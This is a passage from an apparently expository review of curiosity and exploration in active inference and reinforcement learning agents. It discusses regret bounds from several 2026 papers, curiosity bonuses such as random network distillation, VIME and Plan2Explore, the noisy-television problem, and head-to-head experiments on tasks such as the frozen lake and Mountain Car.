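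### Enough curiosity to keep learning

Wei's agent knew its environment, so its regret bound doesn't cover the cost of learning. Li, Parashar and colleagues (2026), in *Curiosity is Knowledge*, study an agent that has to learn while it acts. At each step *t*, the agent chooses a query *x*, such as a place to take a measurement, and receives a noisy result *y*. A query doesn't change the world or restrict later queries. The agent chooses the query with the highest value of

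$$\lambda_t\,I_t(x)-\mathbb{E}\big[h_t(y)\big]$$

where *I_t(x)* is the expected information and *h_t(y)*, which is never negative, is the agent's estimate of how far the result falls short of the best one. This estimate acts as the cost of the query.

Li and colleagues call the agent *sufficiently curious* if

$$\lambda_t\;\ge\;\min_x\frac{\mathbb{E}[h_t(y)]}{I_t(x)}$$

At least one query must provide information worth its expected cost. The agent chooses the query with the highest score, so its choice must also be worth the cost. Both of the paper's theorems depend on this.

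The first theorem is about finding the truth among a set of separate hypotheses. Let *H*₀ be the agent's initial entropy and λ̄ the largest curiosity weight it uses. The theorem assumes that, on average, the false hypotheses predict a cost at least *A* higher than the true one does. To bring the expected probability of the false hypotheses down to ε, it is then enough to run for

$$T\;\ge\;\frac{\bar\lambda\,H_0}{A\,\varepsilon}$$

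steps. With 1,000 equally likely hypotheses, λ̄ at 1, *A* at 0.1 and ε at 5%, this is about 1,400 steps.

In the proof, the false hypotheses have total probability *w*, so they add at least *Aw* to the query's expected cost. The agent would choose the query only if it yielded at least *Aw*/λ̄ nats. The entropy bound limits the total information to *H*₀, so *w* can't stay high for long.

This argument limits the average of *w* over the *T* steps, whereas the theorem is about the last step. That gap looks repairable, because if the truth is among the hypotheses, the expected probability of the false ones can't rise from one step to the next, so the last value is no higher than the average. More seriously, the entropy bound is an average over every world the agent considers possible, and the theorem is about one of them. In a single world, the expected information is only guaranteed not to exceed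 *H*₀ divided by that world's prior probability. With 1,000 equally likely hypotheses, the argument's bound on the number of steps is therefore 1,000 times higher.

The assumption about *A* is also stricter than it looks because it concerns costs, not observations. If a query costs the same under every hypothesis, *A* is zero and the theorem gives no limit, even if the query would settle which hypothesis is true. The true hypothesis must also predict a lower cost than the agent expects, so the assumption fails if the true hypothesis is the one that predicts the highest cost.

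The second theorem limits regret. The agent is learning an unknown function, and its belief is a *Gaussian process*, which extends the bell curve to whole functions and usually assumes that nearby inputs give similar outputs. With high probability,

$$R_T\;\le\;\bar\lambda\,\rho_T+L\Big(\sqrt{\zeta_T}+\sqrt{2/\pi}\Big)\sqrt{\kappa\,T\rho_T}+\sum_{t=1}^{T}B_t$$

The first term limits what the agent gives up for information, since ρ*_T* is the most information that any *T* queries could yield. The second term covers errors in the agent's predictions. In it, *L* is how steeply the true regret changes with the outcome, κ depends on the sensor noise, and ζ*_T* grows slowly with time. *B_t* is the largest possible error in the agent's cost estimate at step *t*. If *B_t* stays at 0.1, it adds 100 to the bound over 1,000 steps, so the bound grows linearly with time.

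### Testing different curiosity weights

Li and colleagues tested the first theorem with six hypotheses and four actions, and only one of the actions was informative. They set λ to 2, 0.8 and 0.05 and report that the agent needed enough curiosity to learn reliably. It also learned faster when it initially assigned more probability to the true hypothesis. Learning stalled when the average cost gap was negative, meaning that the false hypotheses predicted lower costs than the true one.

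For the second theorem, the agent looked for the highest point of a curve by taking noisy measurements at any of 200 positions. The researchers set the curiosity weight λ to 6, 3, 1 and 0.3, and the smaller weights led to less regret. These results mainly show that too much curiosity increases regret. The researchers calculated the agent's cost estimate from the true height of the peak, which the agent wouldn't know in practice. When they added a bias to this estimate, regret was higher the longer the bias lasted.

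Both kinds of failure appeared in a simulated power grid, where the agent chose 40 settings and saw four measures of performance. With the curiosity weight λ set to 0.1, 1 and 10, regret levelled off only when the agent was curious enough. Beyond that point, a larger λ led to greater losses before regret levelled off. Each test used five random seeds. The error bars show 0.2 standard deviations, less than half the standard error of an average over five runs, so they understate the uncertainty.

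### The condition can push λ upwards

The regret bound is useful only if λ̄ does not grow too large, but the sufficient-curiosity condition can force it to grow. Suppose every query carries a penalty of 0.25 and the most informative sensor available is 90% accurate. The agent needs a λ of at least 0.68 before the first query and 1.7 before the second. If the readings keep agreeing, it needs about 12 before the third and about 100 before the fourth, because each query offers less information while the penalty stays the same.

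The curve-measuring test has the same difficulty. Its cost is the distance between the measured height and the height of the peak, and the sensor noise has a standard deviation of 0.05. This noise alone keeps the expected cost above about 0.04, even for an agent that measures at the peak every time. Sufficient curiosity therefore requires λ*_t* times the information to be at least 0.04 at every step. Adding this up over *T* steps gives

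$$\bar\lambda\,\rho_T\;\ge\;0.04\,T$$

The left side is the first term of the regret bound, so the bound is linear and can't show that this agent is no-regret. The agent may still do well, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary. With λ at 0.3, the condition requires a query worth at least 0.13 nats, and repeated measurements at one position reach that value only a few times. The value 0.3 was the smallest weight in a sweep where smaller weights did better.

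The paper's practical advice is hard to reconcile with its condition. Li and colleagues recommend starting with a large λ and reducing it as the agent becomes more confident. Elsewhere they suggest raising λ when the expected information gain is small, as it typically is once the agent has become confident.

### Giving up on the best action

Kandemir and Çelikok study what happens when λ stays fixed while the information runs out, for agents that see which state they are in and learn by counting where their actions lead. They measure regret against an agent that already knows the transition probabilities.

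An agent's error in estimating a probability shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of visits, while novelty shrinks as one over the number of visits. Up to constants, after 100 visits the error is 0.1 and the novelty is 0.01, and after 10,000 visits they are 0.01 and 0.0001. An exploration bonus protects the agent from bad luck only if it is large enough to offset the error. Novelty eventually becomes too small to do this, and multiplying it by a constant only delays when that happens.

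Suppose a safe option always pays 0.5 and a risky one pays 1 with a probability that the agent has to learn. The true probability is 0.6, so the risky option is better by 0.1 on average. The agent starts out treating every probability as equally likely, and always takes the option with the higher total of expected reward and λ times novelty. If the risky option has failed *d* more times than it has succeeded, the agent's estimate of its value is

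$$0.5-\frac{d}{2n}$$

where *n* is the number of attempts plus two. The novelty of another attempt is about 1/(2*n*). Both the shortfall and the novelty shrink at the same rate, so λ times novelty makes up for the shortfall only while *d* is less than about λ. Once failures lead by that many, the agent switches to the safe option. It then learns nothing more about the risky one and never goes back.

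With λ at 1, the agent eventually gives up on the better option in two-thirds of runs, compared with 44% with λ at 2 and about 2% with λ at 10. An agent that gives up early loses about 1,000 units over 10,000 attempts. A large λ may still fail in another environment. If the true probability is 0.51, an agent with λ at 10 gives up on the better option in about two-thirds of runs, although it then loses only 0.01 per attempt.

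Theorem 2 in Kandemir and Çelikok's paper generalizes this result. For any fixed λ, there is an environment with four states, two actions and two-step episodes where a greedy novelty-seeking agent can get stuck in this way. With probability at least 1/24, the agent takes the best action at most a fixed number of times, however long it runs, so its expected regret grows linearly. That limit grows roughly with the square of λ, so a designer would need to make λ about ten times larger to avoid the problem over 100 times as many episodes.

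The theorem also covers agents that raise novelty to some power before multiplying it by λ. If the power is above one half and at most one, this bonus shrinks so quickly that the agent can stop choosing the best action. The bonus shrinks too slowly when the power is below one half, so the agent keeps exploring when it should be earning reward. With a power of one quarter, for instance, regret can grow at least as fast as the number of episodes raised to the power of three quarters.

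Kandemir and Çelikok haven't proved that greedy agents also get stuck if they seek information about states as well as novelty. Their standard active inference agent has linear regret for a different reason: it selects actions with a softmax, so it never stops choosing bad ones. State information gain can also cause linear regret by itself, as in the example of the randomly opening door.

Giving up can be reasonable when an option has done badly and the agent has limited time left, because more attempts may lose more reward than they are likely to gain. According to Kandemir and Çelikok, Kolter and Ng proved in 2009 that bonuses shrinking faster than one over the square root of the number of visits can fail in this way. The same work found that a bonus shrinking as one over the number of visits can be close to Bayes-optimal. An agent can therefore have linear regret compared with one that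 knows the environment, but little regret by Wei's standard, which compares it with the best use of its own beliefs.

### Taking the square root of novelty

To fix the mismatch, Kandemir and Çelikok use a general inequality that converts information into reward. If two probability distributions differ by a Kullback-Leibler divergence of *D* nats, the expected reward under one can differ from that under the other by at most

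$$\text{range of possible rewards}\times\sqrt{D/2}$$

With a range of 4 units, a difference of 0.01 nats can change the expected reward by at most 0.28. This suggests replacing λ times novelty with

$$2\times\text{range}\times\sqrt{\ell\times\text{novelty}}$$

plus a smaller correction. The range is that of the agent's estimated future rewards, and ℓ is a factor that grows slowly as the agent gathers data. Their *calibrated* agent uses this bonus, drops state information gain and always takes its best-scoring action.

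In the example with the safe and risky options, the bonus now shrinks more slowly than the shortfall. With ℓ = 1, after about 100 attempts, failures would have to outnumber successes by 28 before the agent gave up. This required margin grows with the square root of the number of attempts, while an option that succeeds 60% of the time tends to accumulate more successes than failures.

The bonus behaves like a λ that rises as novelty falls, with λ becoming ten times larger when novelty is 100 times smaller. If the delivery robot's designer switches the units from pounds to pence, the range and the bonus both become 100 times larger, so the robot's choices stay the same.

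With *X* states, *A* actions and at most Γ states that can follow any one action, Theorem 3 limits the calibrated agent's regret over *T* steps, in episodes of *H* steps, to roughly

$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\Gamma XAT}$$

times constants and logarithmic factors. If the agent runs 100 times longer, this limit becomes only ten times larger, so the average loss per step falls. For shorter runs, other terms can dominate. With ten states, four actions and five-step episodes, the simple formula applies only after about 500,000 steps. The bound also assumes that the agent's states keep every distinction that matters. If the agent treats different situations as the same state, this can add a loss in proportion to the number of episodes.

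The calibrated agent has no advantage if its reward function stays fixed. Kandemir and Çelikok compare it with Bayes-UCBVI, a reinforcement learning method that gives each action an optimistic value based on the agent's uncertainty. The bound for Bayes-UCBVI is smaller by a factor of √Γ, which is three if nine states can follow an action. Novelty covers errors in the agent's whole forecast of the next state, but a fixed reward depends on only one weighted average of that forecast.

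### Goals chosen from the agent's own data

The wider coverage does help if someone chooses the agent's goals after seeing its data. Suppose an action leads to one of 100 equally likely states and the agent has tried it 400 times. If someone chose half of the states in advance and gave each a reward of 1, the agent's errors would mostly cancel, and its estimate of the average reward would typically be off by about 0.025. If someone saw the data first and gave that reward only to states that had come up fewer than the expected four times, the errors would add up, and the agent would underestimate the average by about 0.2.

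Bayes-UCBVI accounts for only the smaller error, so it can stop choosing the best action. Kandemir and Çelikok prove that its regret can then be almost linear. Novelty doesn't depend on the goal, so the calibrated agent's bonus covers every goal at once if the agent starts with a uniform prior.

Theorem 4 calculates the price of this protection for a particular family of environments with *S* states, where an adversary knows the true probabilities and chooses a goal before each of *K* episodes:

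| Situation | Regret, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors |
|---|---|
| Goals fixed in advance | √(*SK*) |
| Goals chosen from the data, best possible agent | *S*<sup>3/4</sup>√*K* |
| Goals chosen from the data, agent that doesn't learn from past goals | *S*√*K* |

With 10,000 states, regret is at least ten times larger for any agent when an adversary chooses goals based on the data, and 100 times larger for an agent that ignores the information in past goals. Past goals contain information because the adversary used the true probabilities to choose them. Active inference has no variable for where preferences come from, so its agents ignore this information and belong in the last row. The calibrated agent matches the rate in that row, and no other agent of this kind can improve on it by more than logarithmic factors.

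An adversary who knows the true probabilities is unusual, but goals also depend on the data when an agent learns them from experience, as the frozen-lake agents did when they learned to prefer whatever kept happening to them. The calibrated agent's guarantee holds whatever rule sets the goals. But older methods that directly limit the error in the whole forecast provide the same kind of protection, so this protection doesn't depend on measuring information.

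### Do the two 2026 papers disagree?

Li and colleagues conclude that enough curiosity leads to both learning and no regret, while Kandemir and Çelikok prove that any fixed λ can fail. The settings differ, since Li and colleagues' agent can query any point at any time, while Kandemir and Çelikok's has to move through states whose transitions it is still learning. But the results would be compatible even in the same setting, because the amount of curiosity that Li and colleagues count as "enough" can increase at every step.

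Suppose an agent keeps measuring the same point. After *n* measurements, its remaining uncertainty is proportional to 1/√*n*, and the next measurement yields about 1/(2*n*) nats of information. If the expected cost is proportional to the remaining uncertainty, the λ required for sufficient curiosity grows with √*n*. Kandemir and Çelikok find the same rate necessary for novelty-seeking agents. If the cost also includes sensor noise, as in the curve-measuring test, the required λ grows with *n*. A designer who sets λ once may therefore satisfy the condition at the start of a run and violate it later.

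Three papers each claim a first in this area. In 2024, Wei claimed, "to our knowledge", the first regret bound for active inference agents in reward-seeking tasks. Li and colleagues, who don't cite Wei, claim the first theoretical guarantee for agents that minimise expected free energy. Their claim seems right only if it refers to agents that are still learning about their environment. Kandemir and Çelikok acknowledge both papers and claim to be first only for their own kind of guarantee.

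Both 2026 papers are preprints, from February and October. Kandemir and Çelikok disclose that they used AI at every stage of the work, and say they checked the results repeatedly. The idea of studying goals chosen from the data came out of a long exchange between the first author and Claude Opus 5.5. The safe-and-risky example and earlier work by Kolter and Ng both support Kandemir and Çelikok's point about fixed weights without relying on their proofs. Theorem 4 is newer and harder to check, so it would benefit most from independent review.

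### Same total, different behaviour

A regret bound limits the total loss, and very different behaviour can produce the same total. Suppose an agent can earn up to 5 units per episode and its regret over 10,000 episodes is 100. It may have lost 0.1 units in each of 1,000 episodes, or earned nothing in 20 episodes where it could have earned 5. The bound doesn't identify which actions caused the losses, and it allows any single loss that fits within the total.

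The bound doesn't guarantee that exploration ever ends, either. An agent could explore in episodes 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, losing one unit each time. Its regret would grow with the square root of the number of episodes, so it would still be a no-regret agent. It would explore only 100 times in the first 10,000 episodes, but it would never stop exploring.

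## Comparison with curiosity bonuses in reinforcement learning

A reinforcement learning agent that maximises only its task reward has little to go on until it finds some. Designers often help it along with a *curiosity bonus*, an extra reward *b* for novelty, surprise or learning. At each step the agent then receives

$$r_t=r_t^{\text{task}}+\lambda\,b_t$$

where λ is again the curiosity weight. Expected free energy also adds weighted information to a measure of success, so an active inference agent may be no different from a reinforcement learning agent with a well-chosen bonus. Whether it is depends on how the program computes *b* and what it does with the result.

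### Visit counts and prediction errors

The simplest bonus rewards the agent for going where it has rarely been. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) notes that earlier work used bonuses of both 1/*n* and 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of times the agent has visited a state. Kolter and Ng proved that an agent can give up on the best action if its bonus shrinks faster than 1/√*n*, as 1/*n* does. Counting works well in a small maze, but in a video game almost every screen is new, so almost every count is one. Some researchers therefore use *pseudo-counts*, which give a new screen a higher count the more it resembles earlier ones.

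A different kind of bonus rewards the agent for being wrong. The agent predicts what it will see next, and the bonus is the size of its error. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, point out that an agent predicting every pixel would stay curious about leaves moving in a breeze, which it can neither predict nor affect. They therefore trained a neural network to look at two successive images and work out which action the agent had taken between them. The network has no reason to keep track of the leaves, because they don't help with this task. A second network predicts the next set of features, and the bonus is

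$$b_t=\tfrac12\big\|\hat\phi(s_{t+1})-\phi(s_{t+1})\big\|^2$$

where φ is the list of features the first network extracts and φ̂ is the prediction. With this bonus and no reward from the game, an agent got through a significant part of the first level of *Super Mario Bros*.

In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018), Burda, Edwards and colleagues removed the task reward from 54 environments, most of them Atari games. The curious agents outscored a random agent in 70% or 75% of the Atari games, depending on the features they used. The researchers suggest this is because game designers tend to reward progress with something new to see.

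Some of the agents' behaviour would have been hard to guess from the bonus. They learned to avoid dying, although dying carried no penalty, because it sent them back to the start of the game, which they could already predict. When curious agents controlled both paddles in *Pong*, their rallies eventually became so long that the game's emulator malfunctioned.

### The noisy television

Prediction error has a well-known weakness as a curiosity bonus, which Pathak and colleagues illustrate with Jürgen Schmidhuber's example of an agent watching white noise on a television. The agent can never predict the next pixel, so its error stays high however long it watches.

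Burda and colleagues had not seen this happen in their games, so they built an environment to test it. An agent started in one room of a nine-room maze and earned a reward for reaching the furthest room. With only this reward, the agent never found the goal. With a prediction-error bonus added, it usually learned to reach the goal every time. The researchers then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an extra action that changed the channel at random. Learning slowed drastically, though some agents eventually reached the goal consistently.

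The features that Pathak and colleagues designed to ignore distractions such as leaves moving in the wind didn't prevent this. Those features filter out noise that the agent can't influence, but this agent could change the television channel. Since a change of channel reveals which action the agent took, a network trained to identify actions is likely to encode it.

A coin that the agent already knows to be fair shows why the attraction doesn't fade. One common measure of prediction error is the surprise of the result, which is the same for heads and tails:

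$$-\ln P(\text{result})=\ln 2=0.69\text{ nats}$$

Over 1,000 tosses of a fair coin, the agent collects 693 nats of bonus. Squared error has the same problem. If heads is 1 and tails is 0, the best prediction is 0.5, so the squared error is 0.25 on every toss.

Parameter information gain measures how much the result changes the agent's belief about the coin's bias θ. The agent is already certain of the bias, so its belief is the same before and after the toss:

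$$D_{KL}\big[Q(\theta\mid\text{result})\,\|\,Q(\theta)\big]=0$$

Expected free energy doesn't avoid the problem automatically, because its state information gain can also stay high forever, as with the door that leads to a random room.

### Predicting a random network

*Random network distillation* keeps prediction error but changes what the agent has to predict. The designer creates a neural network *f* with random weights and never trains it. A second network, *f̂*, learns to copy its output for each observation *o* that the agent makes, and the bonus is the error of the copy:

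$$b_t=\big\|\hat f(o_t)-f(o_t)\big\|^2$$

The error tends to be small for observations like those the agent has already made. When the agent watches a coin being flipped, it has to predict what *f* outputs for the face it sees, not which face will come up. Since *f* always gives the same output for the same image, the second network can learn the outputs for both faces, and the curiosity bonus for watching the coin shrinks.

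Burda and colleagues tested this bonus on six Atari games in which rewards are hard to find. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, their agent scored 8,152 on average, compared with 2,497 for an agent without a bonus and 4,753 for an average human player. An agent with an ordinary prediction-error bonus scored only 400 and ended up moving back and forth between two rooms. The game sometimes repeated the agent's previous action at random, so near the doorway the agent could not predict which room it would be in next. This uncertainty had the same effect as a noisy television. The prediction-error agent did much better in *Venture*, where it scored 1,712, compared with 1,859 for random network distillation and zero with no bonus.

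Once the distillation agent had collected every reward it could reliably get, it often began interacting with dangerous objects. In *Montezuma's Revenge* it jumped back and forth over a moving skull. The researchers suggest that these situations are hard to reach and so were rare in the agent's experience. An observer could perhaps have predicted this behaviour, but only by knowing what the agent had seen during training.

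It is also hard to predict how quickly the bonus will fade. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) points out that the bonus is a distance between the outputs of two networks, with no fixed scale, and that its rate of decline depends on how the second network learns. When Burda and colleagues ran more copies of a game at once, they trained the second network on a smaller share of the data so that the bonus would shrink at the same rate as before.

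### Rewarding changes in belief

*VIME* (2016), by Rein Houthooft and colleagues, rewards the agent for changing its mind about how the world works. The agent predicts the next state with a *Bayesian neural network*, which has a probability distribution over its weights θ instead of one fixed value for each. *Noisy Natural Gradient as Variational Inference* (2017) gives the full reward as

$$r_t=r_t^{\text{task}}+\lambda\,D_{KL}\big[P(\theta\mid\text{history},a_t,s_{t+1})\,\|\,P(\theta\mid\text{history})\big]$$

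This bonus, averaged over the next states that the agent expects, equals the agent's parameter information gain. An active inference agent estimates the gain before it acts, while the VIME agent receives the bonus after it sees the result. In the milk example from the start, which concerns a state rather than a parameter, an agent rewarded afterwards would receive 0.57 nats if the milk smelled off and 0.14 if it didn't. An agent that plans ahead would value the sniff at 0.25 nats in either case.

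The exact belief about a large network's weights is too hard to compute, so VIME approximates it, and the choice of approximation affects the agent's behaviour. *Noisy Natural Gradient as Variational Inference* compared the original approximation with a more accurate one on three tasks, using the same method to train the policy. The more accurate approximation made exploration considerably more efficient on all three.

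Another approximation trains several models of the world and measures how much their predictions differ. *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models* (2020) uses this difference as the bonus in an agent called Plan2Explore. In an unfamiliar place the predictions differ, so the bonus is high. With enough data, all the models predict the average outcome, even if the outcome itself is random, and the bonus falls to zero. After exploring without any task reward, Plan2Explore achieved the best results of its time on 20 simulated control tasks, both with no further training and after a little practice with the reward.

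A coin whose bias the agent doesn't know shows how these bonuses change with experience. Suppose the agent initially considers every bias equally likely, then sees heads and tails equally often. To calculate the disagreement bonus, suppose there are many models, each with a bias drawn from the agent's current belief.

| Average bonus for the next toss | First toss | After 100 tosses | Eventually |
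|---|---|---|---|
| Visit count, 1/√*n* | 1 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Surprise, in nats | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Squared prediction error | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Disagreement (variance) | 0.083 | 0.0024 | 0 |
| Parameter information gain, in nats | 0.19 | 0.005 | 0 |

The rows use different units, so only the change along each row is meaningful. The visit-count bonus shrinks with every toss but doesn't depend on what the agent already knew. An agent told in advance that the coin was fair would still receive the full bonus for its first toss. Disagreement and information gain both shrink roughly as 1/*n*, faster than the visit-count bonus.

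Suppose the agent could earn a task reward of 0.1 instead of tossing the coin, and λ is 1. An agent rewarded for parameter information gain tosses the coin three times, whatever comes up, and then takes the reward. An agent rewarded for surprise, once it knows the coin is fair, will toss it forever. Both agents are easy to predict, but only the first stops giving up task reward to satisfy its curiosity.

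*Learning to See through Action* (2026) uses a robot's model of the world to generate a curiosity signal, which guides the robot towards experiences that will improve its vision. The main measure of success is how well the vision model reconstructs unseen images.

### An agent built to ignore noise

Theorists had already separated information from noise in a much more general setting. A *knowledge-seeking agent* has no task reward and acts only to learn which environment it is in. Laurent Orseau's early version sought high-entropy observations. In 2013, Orseau, Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter introduced a version that instead maximises its expected information gain about the environment.

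*On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) explains that in a random environment, the entropy-seeking agent pays attention to noise when it should be working out which environment it is in. The information-seeking agent doesn't have this problem.

Suppose an agent can either read the 90% sensor or toss a fair coin. Before the first reading, both results are completely unpredictable, with an entropy of 0.69 nats, so an agent that seeks entropy is indifferent. After one reading, the entropy of the sensor's next result falls to 0.47 nats, so this agent prefers the coin. An agent that seeks information values the first reading at 0.37 nats, the second at 0.15 and the coin at zero, so it chooses the sensor both times.

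*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that the two agents have the same objective if every environment they consider is deterministic. Each hypothesis then predicts exactly one observation, so an observation can be unpredictable only because the agent doesn't know which hypothesis is true. This also helps explain why prediction error can work well in games with little randomness but fail at a doorway.

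The knowledge-seeking agent gains information about which environment it is in. Because the environment is fixed, this corresponds to parameter information gain. Kandemir and Çelikok made much the same choice when they kept only novelty in their corrected active inference agent.

### Curiosity calculated now or learned earlier

Forecasting an agent depends partly on when its program calculates the drive to explore. A standard active inference agent calculates it each time it acts. *Scaling active inference* (Tschantz, Baltieri and colleagues, 2019) applies this to robots with continuous movements, which have infinitely many possible plans. At each step, the program draws 1,000 random plans of 12 actions, scores them by expected free energy and keeps the best 100. It then draws new plans that resemble those, repeats this for ten rounds and takes the first action of the average plan.

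In most agents with a curiosity bonus, by contrast, the bonus changes the weights of a policy network during training. The trained network then turns observations directly into actions, so the program doesn't need to calculate the bonus again.

Removing the bonus after training has no effect, because the policy has already learned the habits the bonus encouraged. To remove those habits, a designer has to train the policy further without the bonus. In an agent that plans by expected free energy, however, setting λ, the weight on the epistemic term, to zero can change the next action. Tschantz and colleagues set λ to zero in some of their experiments.

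The timing also affects how quickly curiosity fades. A planning agent can lose interest in a room as soon as it is certain about the room. Tschantz and colleagues describe most exploration in reinforcement learning as *reactive*, because an agent has to come across something informative before it can learn to seek it out. Such an agent may keep going back after it has nothing left to learn, until further training removes the habit.

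If the designer stops training, the habit can last indefinitely. Suppose a cleaning robot's training ends while a building's east wing is still new to it. A fixed policy without memory may keep sending the robot there every day, because nothing it sees can change its weights. An outside observer can predict this robot more easily than one whose curiosity still responds to what it finds.

These differences don't follow the boundary between the two fields. Tinker, Doya and Tani (2025), in *Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration*, used reinforcement learning to train a policy with expected free energy as the objective. Their program doesn't use expected free energy to choose the next action, and it measures information gain only after each observation arrives. Plan2Explore, by contrast, is a reinforcement learning agent that plans for novelty it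 expects to find. To predict what any of these agents will do, an observer needs to know what its program does at each step, not just the name of the theory behind it.

### Who sets the weight, and who can see it

A designer who uses a curiosity bonus has to choose its weight, λ. In a short test on Atari games with few rewards, Burda and colleagues gave the bonus a weight of 0.01 and the game's reward a weight of 1, without tuning. The bonus improved the score in four out of five games.

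Sajid and colleagues describe the absence of such a parameter as an advantage of active inference, though they acknowledge that the precision of the agent's priors plays a similar role. The advantage seems small, because the designer still sets the weight by choosing the scale of the preferences. *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2021) suggests that an agent could in principle learn all such settings by minimising a single objective, but adds that very little work has been done on this.

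The bonus's effective weight can also change while the λ in the program's settings stays fixed. Burda and colleagues divide the distillation bonus by a running estimate of how much the agent's total bonus varies. This keeps the bonus on a similar scale in different games, but the effective weight can rise as the raw bonus shrinks, which a forecaster who knew only λ would miss.

Curiosity is usually easier to see in an agent that plans than in one trained with a curiosity bonus. The planning agent's program calculates pragmatic and epistemic value separately for every plan, so an observer can print both and see which one decided the choice. A policy network typically outputs only the probability of each action. An observer could record the bonus during training, but this wouldn't show how much the bonus influenced a later action.

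Some reinforcement learning agents are easier to interpret than this. The distillation agent estimates its future task reward and its future bonus separately. Burda and colleagues used the task reward estimate to judge when the agent had collected all the rewards it could get reliably, and so noticed that it then turned to the skulls. But an active inference agent whose critic combines everything into one score, like those of Champion and colleagues, is no easier to interpret than an ordinary policy network.

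### How much of the difference is real?

Several of these bonuses equal or approximate the information gain in expected free energy. VIME's bonus equals parameter information gain on average, Plan2Explore's disagreement approximates it, and the knowledge-seeking agent maximises it directly. *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* concludes that active inference maps fairly easily onto existing deep reinforcement learning algorithms. Tschantz and colleagues say that recognising the overlap has little practical benefit by itself, but they expect some benefit from treating rewards as probabilities and exploration as part of a single objective.

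Even the bonus may be unnecessary, because a Bayes-optimal reward maximiser, the standard of comparison in Wei's analysis, already seeks information whenever the information would improve its choices.

Experiments by Sajid and colleagues support this case. They varied the rewards on the frozen lake, gave active inference agents matching preferences, and compared them with a Bayesian reinforcement learning agent, which keeps a belief about its environment and acts on random samples from that belief. With a reward of 100 for the goal and −100 for the hole, the Bayesian agent averaged 99.8 and the active inference agent 99.5. When only the hole mattered, both scored zero. Sajid and colleagues describe an "implicit equivalence" between the two approaches when preferences are treated as rewards.

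An agent that minimises expected free energy and a Bayes-optimal reward maximiser can act differently when information is of no use. Suppose the tea drinker has finished its tea and will throw away the carton whatever condition the milk is in. With λ at 1, a sniff is still worth 0.25 nats to the agent that minimises expected free energy, so it will accept a slightly worse outcome to sniff. The reward maximiser will not accept any loss, because no reward depends on what it would learn.

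A reinforcement learning agent with an information bonus would also give up some external reward to sniff. Sajid and colleagues write that learning for its own sake would be impossible to motivate from a reinforcement learning perspective. This is true only if "reward" excludes anything the agent generates for itself. A year earlier, Burda and colleagues had trained reinforcement learning agents in 54 environments with curiosity as their only reward.

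Expected free energy includes the value of information in the objective from the start, whereas in reinforcement learning a designer has to decide to add it. The difference matters to a forecaster who knows only which theory an agent's designer followed, because an active inference agent will probably value useless information, while a reinforcement learning agent may or may not. It matters much less to a forecaster who can read the agent's program.

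### Head-to-head experiments

Tschantz, Baltieri and colleagues first tested exploration in Mountain Car, where a car must rock back and forth in a valley to build up enough speed to climb out. Over 100 rounds, their active inference agent reached more of the possible combinations of position and speed than either an otherwise identical agent that sought only reward or an agent that sought reward and added random noise to its actions.

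They then compared active inference with DDPG, a reinforcement learning method that doesn't learn a model of its environment, on two tasks: balancing a pendulum and making a one-legged robot hop. The active inference agent learned both in fewer than 100 rounds, about a tenth as many as DDPG needed. But the researchers had switched off the information term for these tasks because rewards were easy to find, so the result is evidence for learning a model and planning with it, but doesn't show whether curiosity helps.

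*Reinforcement Learning through Active Inference* (Tschantz, Millidge and colleagues, 2020) kept the information term but replaced *G* with the free energy of the expected future. The agents could see the full state, so the term measured only information gain about parameters. In Mountain Car, the agent achieved the best possible performance after a single attempt. Two comparison agents, one that sought only reward and one that also sought actions with unpredictable results, did not on average explore well enough to do the same.

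Curiosity made little difference in a second task, catching a ball in a cup. All the agents learned it in about 20 attempts, probably because random movements were enough to find the reward. In a maze with no reward, the active inference agent covered much more ground in 35 attempts than an agent that moved at random, but that is a weak baseline. These averages come from only four or five runs each.

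The frozen-lake experiments compare scores most directly. Sajid and colleagues ran each agent 200 times for 500 episodes and gave it a score of 100 for reaching the goal. They included Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action directly from experience.

| Agent | Goal stays in place | Goal and hole swap five times |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, 10% random actions | 97.8 | 66.1 |
| Q-learning, randomness fading over time | 80.4 | 65.1 |
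| Bayesian reinforcement learning | 99.8 | 64.4 |
| Active inference | 99.9 | 98.9 |
| Active inference without preferences | 50.0 | 50.2 |

The large gap in the last column comes mainly from the information each agent started with. The active inference agent's model included both possible layouts, so after a swap it only had to infer which one it was in. The reinforcement learning agents had to unlearn the old layout and took about 40 episodes to recover from the first swap. The Bayesian agent recovered more slowly after each swap because it had more old evidence to outweigh. Sajid and colleagues acknowledge that it might have done as well as active inference with a richer model.

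In a more recent experiment, Tinker and colleagues isolated the effect of curiosity within one design. They taught simulated robots to follow commands such as "push red cube", training ten robots on 60 of 180 possible commands and testing them on the other 120. After 60,000 rounds of training, robots with full curiosity succeeded 85.1% of the time, compared with 41% for robots without it. The robots without curiosity reached 80.8% after 120,000 rounds, so curiosity seems to have roughly halved the training needed to reach a similar level.

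None of these experiments compared active inference with visit counts, random network distillation or VIME. The closest comparison was with the agent that sought unpredictable results, which is a weak substitute because it is attracted to noise. The experiments therefore can't show whether expected free energy explores better than a good curiosity bonus.

The researchers didn't measure predictability either. They recorded scores, success rates and how much of an environment the agents covered, but didn't test whether an observer could forecast the agents' actions. A high score is a poor measure of predictability. In the fixed frozen lake, the active inference agent with the standard preferences needed 3.03 moves on average to reach a goal three moves away, so it almost always took a shortest route. But there are three shortest routes, and the average doesn't show whether the agent kept to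 one or switched between them.

The random network distillation experiments offer a small clue about how predictable whole training runs are. When Burda and colleagues repeated their best setting in *Montezuma's Revenge* with ten random seeds instead of five, they found a large discrepancy in performance. They thought this was probably because scores depended heavily on single choices, such as whether the agent went left or right from the first room, though small changes to their code may also have contributed. Someone who had the full program but not the random seed could have badly mispredicted how well a particular run would do.

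## Exploration where mistakes cannot be undone

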